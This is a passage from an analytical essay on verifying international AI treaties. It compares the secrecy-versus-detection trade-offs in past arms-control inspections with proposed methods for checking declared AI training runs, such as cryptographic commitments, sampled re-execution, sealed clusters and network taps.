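In the last row, the three gains multiply to make the rival eight times as efficient. An inspector who reads a whole code base may see many more than three methods, including some the rival would never have found, and will also see how they fit together.

Regular access matters more than a single leak. If inspectors saw every new method on the day a developer first used it, a rival that used to be four months behind in methods would no longer be behind at all. The leader would permanently lose an advantage of

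3^(4 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.44,

equivalent to 44% more computing power. With a lag of 14 months, it would lose an advantage of 3.6-fold. A state whose secrets leak quickly anyway therefore has less to lose from inspections than one that guards them well.

Delay is a cheap form of protection, but it also makes the report less useful. Suppose a developer first uses the method at the start of a three-month training run, and the rival would have had it a month after the run ended:

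| When the inspector gets the records | Use of the method given away | What other states can still do |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 months | Object before the run begins |
| After 1 month | 3 months | Stop the run a third of the way through |
| After 3 months | 1 month | Respond to a finished model |
| After 4 months | None | Respond to a model that may already have spread |

If the rival's lag grew to 14 months, the developer would want to wait that long, and by then it might have replaced the model.

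The parties could let the developer report each day how much compute the run had used, but hand over the revealing settings and code only months later. The developer would have to commit to those records at the start, for example cryptographically, so that any later change could be detected. This would suit a compute cap, which depends on the daily figures, but not a ban on particular methods, because the evidence of a violation would be in the records that arrive late.

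### Leaders and followers

A state's view of inspections depends partly on whether it is ahead. Daley imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China keep developing AI but declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both would benefit if neither expects a small lead to last and if a surprise by either would force the other into an expensive emergency effort. But if a large enough lead could become permanent, advance warning mainly helps the state that is behind, so the leader would have little reason to take part.

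The two sides would also learn different things. If both showed their code, the follower would probably learn more new methods than the leader. The leader would learn how close the follower was and what was holding it back, such as a shortage of chips or unreliable hardware. A follower may have good reason to hide such weaknesses. Britain opposed military inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were, according to Coe and Vaynman.

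They also found that the United States favoured inspections during the Cold War because it thought its open society already gave the Soviet Union a lot of information. On AI, its relative openness is still a reason to want inspections in China, but its lead is a reason to avoid them at home. That lead doesn't extend to every method, since laboratories outside China have adopted DeepSeek's GRPO training method. A capability lag doesn't show who has the better methods, so neither government can be sure which of them would gain more from an exchange.

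This uncertainty could make a deal easier to reach. A government that can't tell whether it is ahead in methods may prefer equal disclosure to the risk of being surprised. But each government might instead assume that it has more to lose from disclosure than the other.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley agrees that better instruments should let states verify more with fewer visits, but argues that they can also make agreement harder. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also find other information in it. Even a series of reports that say only whether a laboratory complied may reveal when it runs experiments. A rival can combine these reports with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and publications to estimate when the next model is due. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again with better AI in a few years,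 so the host has to consider what future software might find in it.

He describes a cycle in which a state that fears such analysis restricts the data it hands over, so the other side becomes less certain that the state is complying. Politicians who oppose the agreement then use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Improvements in AI speed up the cycle because they help both inspectors and spies.

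In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis makes it easier to reach the minimum level of detection with the same access, but it also makes that access more dangerous to the host. Whether a deal becomes more or less likely depends on which effect is larger, so Daley's claim may be true of some new instruments but not of all.

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) helps distinguish technologies that make agreement easier from those that make it harder. A better satellite usually makes agreement easier, because states would use it to watch each other with or without a treaty. A tool that needs the host's permission helps only if the host can control what it collects and confirm that it collects nothing else. To give that assurance, the inspecting state may have to reveal how the tool works, which it may want to keep secret. Technology that makes cheating easier to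 hide makes agreement harder, because inspectors then need to see more.

As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He doesn't think it's enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they shouldn't have seen. He wants the treaty's technical body to state in advance what each instrument could reveal, then test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data.

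To verify a compute cap, a filterable system might report that a cluster stayed below the limit but withhold the second-by-second readings behind that result. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that the approach would work for monitoring large AI clusters. He also accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

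### The optimists' reply

Harack and colleagues are considerably more hopeful. They think states can't yet verify rules about AI work in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They hold this view while assuming that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that future treaties may still have to cover.

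They argue that the trade-off depends on how an inspection works. If a check could prove compliance and reveal nothing else, there might be no trade-off. One scheme they describe would put simple verification devices in data centres and send the sensitive calculations to a separate facility that both sides had inspected and trusted. The facility would return answers without exposing the underlying data.

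A state can't prove that no secret project exists anywhere, but inspectors can partly address this problem by checking how the state uses its limited number of chips. If they can account for 95% of its known computing time, any forbidden work on those chips has to fit into the remaining 5%. This count would still miss chips that the state made or bought secretly.

Their report synthesizes research and expert discussion, and no pair of rival states has tried such a system at scale. Their argument is more convincing for chip counts and total compute than for methods. They think controlling algorithms would require controls on people and would be particularly difficult because algorithms may be extremely sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe similarly expect states to refuse to disclose their algorithms, and suggest treaties that restrict what states do with AI instead of what they build.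 Inspections under such treaties would be less intrusive, but other states could respond to a violation only after the harm was done.

Even for data centres, the optimists' schedule depends on serious work starting early. Harack and colleagues expect that it would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full-scale verification. Governments would therefore have to start paying for the equipment before they knew whether they could agree on a treaty.

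## How earlier arms treaties separated evidence from secrets

Arms inspectors have had to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes, one missile from another, and weapons plants from ordinary factories, usually in countries that didn't want them to see anything else. Governments have tried inspection quotas, covers, partial X-rays and sealed machines to let inspectors answer these questions without learning other secrets. Some of these methods worked for years, while others never got beyond negotiations or trials.

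### Nuclear tests: quotas, then joint measurements

In the talks that led to the 1963 test-ban treaty, negotiators needed a way to tell whether a tremor inside the Soviet Union came from an earthquake or a secret nuclear test. Seismometers abroad couldn't always distinguish the two, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. But in a closed country, almost everything else the inspectors might see was secret. When Moscow withdrew an early offer of inspections in November 1961, it said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

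The negotiators tried to limit spying by limiting the number of visits. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept inspections after all, but Moscow would allow only two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many visits they needed.

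A quota on inspections doesn't limit what inspectors see once they arrive, and it may provide little assurance. If 100 unexplained tremors occurred in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would give them a 3% chance of finding the test, and seven visits a 7% chance. They could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The treaty signed that summer banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library notes. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

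The United States and the Soviet Union made more progress when they measured explosions together. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but doubts about verification delayed ratification for years. In 1987 negotiators agreed on a joint experiment to break the impasse, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Soviet monitors measured an American test in Nevada, and American monitors measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans used a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The treaty came into force in December 1990, with rules that let the host block signals from the cable that were unrelated to the explosion's size.

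Seismologists from many countries did similar work on a larger scale through the Group of Scientific Experts, which began meeting in 1976. The group held worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, before governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty isn't in force, but its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The stations show where an explosion happened and roughly how big it was, but very little about the bomb's design.

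### An X-ray of part of a missile

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both missiles left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Inspectors could therefore tell whether a canister held an SS-20 by measuring a difference of 20 centimetres, while the rest of the SS-25's design stayed secret.

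Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the factory and watched its exits day and night, but could not go in. They measured every large railcar, and eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened. They could scan the other missiles with CargoScan, an American X-ray machine big enough for a railcar.

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, specified which part of the missile CargoScan could image. The image covered the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Within that area, it showed only two strips, along the top and bottom edges of the missile. It excluded everything within 69.5 centimetres of the centre line, probably including the shape of the solid fuel. The strips were enough to show where the casing began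 to curve at each end, and therefore how long the stage was.

The memorandum also made it possible for the Soviet side to check that the Americans kept to these limits:

1. Soviet staff marked the railcar where the scan had to start and stop, and could shield the parts that the Americans were not allowed to see.
2. They placed radiation detectors inside and outside the permitted area.
3. The Americans told them before switching on the X-ray, and Soviet staff could measure the beam with their own instruments.
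4. After the scan, both sides read the detectors.
5. If the beam had gone too far, the Americans erased the image while Soviet staff watched, then scanned the missile again.

In early March 1990 a missile left the factory before the two sides had agreed that CargoScan was ready. The Soviet side asked how the machine stored its data, and worried about what design details it might reveal and whether the X-rays would affect the fuel, a former inspector recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015). The railcar sat in a building under joint guard for more than a week. On 9 March the Soviet side opened the canister so the inspectors could look inside, then removed the railcar without a scan. Two more missiles left unscanned that day, and the US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at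 Votkinsk and agreed on changes, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and scans began before the end of the month.

The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and the inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until their mandate ended in 2001. They succeeded there, but the United States later accused Russia of developing a different banned missile elsewhere, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

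### How much missile data to share

During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements, called telemetry, such as its acceleration, its temperature and the moment each stage separates. A rival who can read this data learns whether the missile is a new type, how much weight it can carry and how many warheads it can release, all of which mattered for arms limits. The rival also learns how well the missile performs.

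The SALT II agreement of 1979 banned encrypting telemetry from missile tests only where this would impede verification. The Soviet Union encrypted much of its data and argued with the United States for years about whether the agreement allowed it. The START treaty of 1991 replaced that vague rule with a requirement to broadcast the data openly and hand over recordings, with limited exceptions.

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, had no limit on new types of missile, so its inspectors didn't need telemetry to check compliance. Each party still shared data on up to five flights a year to promote openness, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspectors also visited missile bases to count warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still see how many there were, according to the Arms Control Association.

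Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and stopped sharing telemetry after it suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Russia claimed it would still respect the treaty's main limits. Nothing suggests that the covers or the telemetry rules had failed to protect Russia's secrets, but Russia and the United States were by then on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

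### Managed access in chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors from an international organisation, the OPCW, visit private companies as well as military sites to check whether a plant makes or diverts chemicals for weapons. The companies want to protect their recipes, customers' names and equipment details.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for short-notice challenge inspections, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists and the substances they break down into. An instrument set up this way can check for listed chemicals without identifying the company's own product. If the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable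 effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. The OPCW classifies what its staff learn, and they must keep it secret even after they leave the organization.

Britain practised such inspections at its own military sites before the convention was signed, and chemical companies in several countries took part in trials. The chemical industry helped shape the rules and largely supported the result.

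Routine inspections of declared sites have gone well. The OPCW has carried out thousands at industrial plants, and in July 2023 it supervised the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Hidden activity has been much harder to control. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stocks it had declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. As of 2025, no government had ever requested a challenge inspection, so the strictest form of managed access had been tested only in exercises. Countries have also exempted themselves from some inspection rules. American law forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

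### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. From 1995, diplomats worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants, and would have allowed random visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

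Inspectors would have had to judge what a laboratory's work was for. Daley notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Counting equipment or measuring stocks would not have been enough, since someone can grow a dangerous quantity from a small sample in days. Collecting evidence could also have exposed secrets, because a company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, and an inspector who swabs it for identification could carry away living cells and grow more.

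Drug companies lobbied against intrusive visits, and the American government cited the risk to confidential business information as one reason for rejecting the protocol. But commercial secrecy can't explain the failure by itself, because the draft gave hosts a good deal of control over what visitors saw, and chemical companies with similar worries had accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The United States also wanted to protect its research on defences against biological attack. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that this research included secret projects, one of which had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment. The American government opposed this, and also argued that the visits would not catch cheaters. If it was right about the visits, better protection for company secrets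 would have made the protocol easier to accept without making it any better at detecting violations.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

No treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. Inspectors would need to do this if states agreed to dismantle warheads, because a state could cheat by handing over fakes and keeping the real ones.

Warheads give off gamma rays, and each radioactive material emits them at particular energies. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists pointed a portable detector at a missile launch tube on the Soviet cruiser Slava and identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Zucker and his colleagues considered such measurements harmless because they don't reveal a warhead's detailed design. Weapons laboratories were more cautious because a precise measurement can show the exact mix of materials, which governments keep secret.

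Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, which works as follows:

1. The host brings a closed container and declares that it holds a warhead.
2. A detector inside a shielded cabinet measures the radiation.
3. A computer in the same cabinet calculates a few properties, such as the mass of the plutonium and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.
4. It compares each with a limit agreed in advance. For weapons-grade plutonium, the ratio has to be below 0.1.
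5. A green or red light shows the result, and the machine deletes the measurements.

Ratios of 0.03 and 0.09 both give a green light, so the inspector can't tell them apart. But the limits have to stay fixed. If an inspector could change the mass limit and repeat the test, each answer would halve the range of possible values, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

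The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, worked together on such machines from 1996 to 2002. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to Russian visitors on a real weapon component. Britain and Norway began building another in 2007. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, Britain had to design the project so that it taught the Norwegians nothing about making them. These projects showed that the method can work in a laboratory, but no government has yet had to rely on it against a rival that might cheat.

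The green light also doesn't prove that the plutonium came from a warhead, since any lump with the right mass and ratio would pass. A better test would compare the object with a warhead known to be real, but the machine would then need to store a detailed, secret measurement of that warhead.

### A comparison that reveals nothing

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston found a way around this problem in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). They applied the zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, to a physical object. The inspector first chooses a reference warhead, for example from a missile in service, where a fake would be useless to the host. The test then shows whether another object matches the reference.

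A source sends neutrons through the object to a set of detectors on the other side. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the negative of that picture. If m neutrons on average should reach a detector through a real warhead, and N is a total that both sides have agreed on, then

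secret starting count (average N − m) + neutrons through the object (average m) = final count (average N).

Suppose N is 5,000 and a detector behind a dense part should receive 2,000 neutrons. The host loads it with about 3,000 counts. A detector behind a thin part might start with about 500 counts and receive 4,500 neutrons. With a real warhead, both finish near 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture. The random variation around 5,000 reveals nothing either, because the sum of two such random counts varies in the same way however the total is divided between them.

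With a fake, the picture is not blank. If 2,400 neutrons pass where there should be 2,000, the detector finishes near 5,400 instead of 5,000. The normal variation is about √5,000 ≈ 71, so the inspector would notice the difference.

The host could still try to cheat by loading one set of detectors with the negative of the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. The host has a 50% chance of guessing correctly in one round, and after n independent rounds

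chance of cheating successfully = (1/2)ⁿ,

which is about 3% after five rounds and 0.1% after ten.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea with computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, tested it physically on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. Matching patterns gave an almost uniform result, and different ones stood out. The experiment used no nuclear material. As with any comparison, if the reference is a fake, an identical fake will pass the test.

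### Who can trust the machine?

Both sides have to trust the instrument. The host worries that it secretly records or transmits information, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light. Either side could tamper with the instrument if left alone with it for an afternoon, and after it has measured a real warhead, the host won't let anyone take it away for examination.

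Under the INF Treaty, the inspecting side brought three radiation detectors for use at missile bases. The host chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow that type. The other two stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. If the inspectors had hidden a spying device in only one detector, the host had a one-in-three chance of choosing it, and it was certain to choose one if all three had them.

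Inspectors can also choose equipment at random. If the host supplies ten identical machines and has rigged one, an inspector who randomly picks one to use and takes the other nine apart has a 90% chance of finding the rigged one. But both methods work only if experts recognise a hidden change when they see it. Researchers showed in 2013 that someone can sabotage a computer chip during manufacture in a way that an ordinary optical inspection would not detect.

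Two partial solutions avoid modern chips. Philippe and colleagues used detectors filled with tiny liquid droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the measurement needs no electronics. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around a 1970s processor, reasoning that nobody at the time could have sabotaged it for this purpose. Neither is much use for monitoring a data centre, where the instruments would have to keep up with thousands of modern chips.

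### Where AI training fits

Inspectors did best when they had to establish a narrow physical fact, such as the length of a missile stage, the number of objects under a cover or the size of an explosion. Parts of AI verification are similar, since inspectors can count chips and a cap on training compute is a single number. A large training run also lasts long enough for inspectors to act.

Inspectors can't measure training compute with an X-ray or a tape measure, as they could a missile stage. They need records such as training logs, which resemble missile telemetry because the host's own equipment produces them and a rival can use them to judge performance. One encouraging precedent is that negotiators asked for far less telemetry once treaty limits no longer depended on it.

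In other respects AI training looks more like biotechnology. The same machines do permitted and forbidden work, private companies own most of them, and a small sample of the secret can be enough to reproduce it. A ban on certain research would be closest to the biological case, because inspectors would have to judge what people are working on and why. One advantage of a compute limit over biological controls is that advanced chips are much scarcer than fermenters.

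Joint technical work also took a long time, even for simple measurements.

| Joint work | Began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CargoScan at Votkinsk | Treaty signed in December 1987 | In use from March 1990 |
| Measuring underground tests | Agreement of 1987 | Treaty in force in December 1990 |
| Worldwide seismic network | 1976 | Part of a treaty concluded in 1996 |
| Information barriers for warheads | 1996 | Demonstrated, but not used in any treaty |

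CargoScan was first used about 27 months after signature. If an AI treaty's instruments took as long, the treaty would lose much of its effect in the meantime. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fixed compute cap would be about 12 times looser by the time inspectors could check it, and at sixfold a year, about 60 times looser. Governments would therefore need to test the instruments before signing, as the seismologists did.

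Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties have had no known major failures. He is fairly optimistic about verifying AI treaties too, arguing that with enough preparation, the main difficulties of monitoring AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. The nuclear record is less reassuring than it sounds, because it wouldn't include undetected cheating, and states agreed to these systems only where they found the inspections tolerable. His conclusion also depends on ways to inspect chips without revealing the owner's secrets, and engineers still have to develop these.

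Baker also finds that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. They repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and governments greatly strengthened the system only after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

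## Checking AI training without seeing the method

Recent proposals for verifying AI treaties tend to have a computer check the developer's secret training records and release only the result. A human inspector who reads the training code may remember the best idea in it, but the two sides can limit a computer's output to a single word and erase its memory afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart credit part of this approach to the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, who proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training. The developer would later have to show that a permitted training run had produced those copies, and a verifier could test the claim by repeating some of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the wider problem into confirming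 that the chips did what the developer declared and confirming that nobody used chips for anything undeclared. Repeating some of the training helps mainly with the first.

### A declared run, step by step

Suppose a treaty sets the example cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer declares a run just below it that will keep 1,000 chips busy for 29 days. The two sides divide the run into 10,000 segments, each of about 10²⁰ FLOP and a little over four minutes. Published designs differ in detail, but a check would go roughly like this:

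1. The state registers the chips, and inspectors count them.
2. Before training starts, the developer sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment to its code, its settings and the order of its training data.
3. At the end of each segment, the developer saves the weights and sends a commitment to them.
4. Once the commitments have arrived, the verifier picks some segments at random.
5. The developer loads the files for those segments into a sealed cluster, a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no open connection to the outside. The cluster checks the files against the commitments. It then repeats the training from the start of each segment and checks that it arrives at the weights the developer committed to.
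6. The cluster reports a pass or a fail, and the two sides erase its memory.

After registration, the state has to show that the chips stay where they are. It can do this with cameras or a timing test. In the timing test, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this test as new but not invasive. The test fails if someone extracts the chip's secret signing key, because another machine can then answer in the chip's place.

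The commitments in steps 2 and 3 stop the developer from rewriting its records after it learns which segments the verifier wants. A program called a hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

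A fingerprint hides a weight file well because nobody can guess billions of numbers. But a rival might guess a short secret. If it suspects that the developer chose one of a thousand possible settings, it can compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing its fingerprint.

The cluster should also check that the initial weights are random numbers from an agreed procedure. If they aren't, the developer may have started from a model it trained earlier, and the compute for that model would be missing from the total.

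Passing the check shows that the sampled parts of the run happened as declared. The developer also has to account for its other chip time to prove that it kept to the cap. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier tests entries in it.

### How many checks are enough

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then

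chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. In a run of 10,000 segments, those checks repeat 3% of the computation, so a sealed cluster of about 30 chips could keep up with a developer using 1,000.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of segments, so shorter segments reduce the amount of training that has to be repeated. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the work. But the developer has to keep ten times as many saved copies of the model as with 10,000 segments. For a model with 17 billion parameters, one copy might take up 200 gigabytes, including the running averages needed to resume training. Ten thousand copies would take up 2,000 terabytes, and a hundred thousand would take up 20,000.

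A 1% error matters much more for a whole country than for one run. At the speed assumed in earlier calculations, a country with a million AI chips performs about 10²⁷ FLOP a month.

| Share of the month's work that is false | Forbidden runs of 10²⁴ FLOP it could hide | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50 | 59 |
| 1% | About 10 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 | About 3,000 |
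| 0.01% | A tenth of one | About 30,000 |

The first row makes the optimists' example less reassuring. Even if inspectors can account for 95% of such a country's computing time, the remaining 5% is enough for about 50 runs at the example cap every month. At a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be enough for only half a run. A low cap therefore requires far more complete records than a high one. The checks themselves would still take little computing, since 3,000 segments of 10²⁰ FLOP make up 0.03% of the month's work.

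The verifier may not need 95%. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, borrows a rule from cryptography. It assumes a cheater who wants to remain undetected, and says that cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

If 1% of segments are false, checking 69 segments gives an even chance of finding at least one false one. That might deter a government that expects a modest gain and a heavy penalty. It would do less to deter one that expects superintelligence to make its position permanent, because no penalty would outweigh the gain.

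### When an honest run fails the check

The sampling formula assumes that an honest segment always passes. In practice, two computers can run the same training code on the same data and get slightly different weights.

Repeating the same training run can give different results because chips round numbers. If a chip that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but thousands of them add up numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and the small differences may grow over many training steps.

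Even a low rate of honest failures would cause trouble. If one honest segment in a thousand fails, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The chance drops to 0.3% only when the rate falls to about one in 100,000. The verifier could accept results that are close but not exact, but this would give a dishonest developer some room to hide violations. If the looser test catches only half of the false segments it checks, 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting a violation affecting 1% of segments, down from 95%.

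A better solution is to make the computation repeat exactly. Cankaya points to Verde, a research system that fixes the order of the additions and uses higher-precision arithmetic. It obtains identical results from a language model on several types of Nvidia chip. Those results were for running a model, and training one would require the same methods across thousands of connected chips. Developers also usually prefer lower precision because it is faster.

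Some checks will still fail, and diplomats will have to decide what the failures mean. Cankaya separates three cases. If the developer can't produce a file that matches its commitment, it has failed the check. If the file matches but repeating the computation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the checking computers disagree with each other, they release no result and both sides investigate. Cankaya wants the parties to measure how often honest faults occur before they rely on the system, and to agree beforehand how to investigate. Otherwise a cheater could pass off a false declaration as a malfunction, or a nervous verifier could treat an honest fault as cheating.

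### Who could both sides trust to run the cluster?

The sealed cluster holds all the developer's secrets while it works, so the developer's government must be sure that the cluster doesn't leak them. The verifier's government must be equally sure that the cluster doesn't always report a pass, regardless of what it finds. Scher and Thiergart call a cluster that satisfies both governments "a tall order".

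Harack and colleagues propose that the sealed cluster be a neutral data centre that the two sides monitor together. But the developer's files would have to be moved there, and a government may hesitate to let them leave its territory.

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build a complex chip that two rival states can both trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the alternative design, the files never leave the developer's site, and each side brings its own computer:

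1. The verifier sends in its choice of segments through a one-way link.
2. Both computers receive the same files, check them against the commitments and repeat the computation.
3. They compare their verdicts and release one only if they agree.
4. The verdict leaves through equipment that the developer controls, which receives the light signal, converts it to electricity and sends out a fresh one. This removes anything that the verifier's computer may have hidden in the light itself.
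5. A glass splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the verifier's computer, which confirms that the developer's equipment passed on the verdict unchanged.

Each government then needs to trust only its own computer. Both must inspect the splitters and one-way links, but these are simple optical parts with no software, and either side could take one to a laboratory at any time.

Guards and cameras would still have to protect the equipment. Cankaya aims for a system that governments can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes in the paper.

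### Other ways to monitor the chips

In the scheme above, the developer decides what to commit to and could leave some work out. A network tap addresses this by computing fingerprints of everything that passes through the cable between a group of chips and the outside. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. If the verifier later asks about a particular hour, the developer must produce the traffic for that hour, including traffic from any work it failed to declare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops this approach as an alternative to putting monitors on every chip.

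Much of the technology for network taps already exists. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that automated stock trading networks already use taps, and that this type of device can process 800 gigabits a second or more. The easiest cable to tap carries requests and answers in and out of a group of chips. During training, however, most data moves between chips within the group, over a faster network where a tap is harder to add and any delay slows training. Cankaya leaves open whether optical splitters would work there.

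Security features inside the chips could give a verifier more information. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing encrypts data while the chip works on it and produces a signed statement of which program ran. The verifier learns the program's identity and result, while the data stay hidden even from the machine's operator. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But the features depend on suppliers that a rival state may not trust, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

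In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that today's confidential computing, which Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support, is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China, and he thinks it might be "foolhardy" to bet against either country if it tried hard to break in.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a separate secure processor beside each AI chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the chip can communicate with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

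Power meters reveal less than any of these, because they collect no code or data. The verifier estimates how much electricity the declared work should have used and compares that with the meter reading. How to make that estimate is still an open research problem, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could show what kind of work the chips were doing if a state wanted to disguise it.

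Limiting the connections between groups of chips could remove the need to inspect the work they do. In one version, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. At one megabyte per second, the slow link can carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second, which is plenty for answering customers. To take part in a larger training run, the group would have to exchange model updates with other groups. For a model with 17 billion parameters at two bytes each, sending a single update would take more than nine hours, whereas an ordinary run exchanges one every few seconds. Better methods of training across distant sites would make this limit less effective.

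The example cap shows another problem with groups of this size. Left alone, 128 chips would reach it in

10²⁴ ÷ (128 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 7½ months.

Slow links between groups are therefore suited to a high cap on training compute. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would also have to check what each group was doing.

| Method | What stays hidden | What the verifier learns |
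|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Content of the traffic | Fingerprints, and the content type if the developer labels it |
| Confidential computing | Data and weights | Which program ran, and its result |
| Power meters | Code, data and weights | Energy use, and so roughly when the chips were busy |
| Slow outside links | Code, data and weights | That the chips could not easily join a large run |

### Proofs instead of a sealed room

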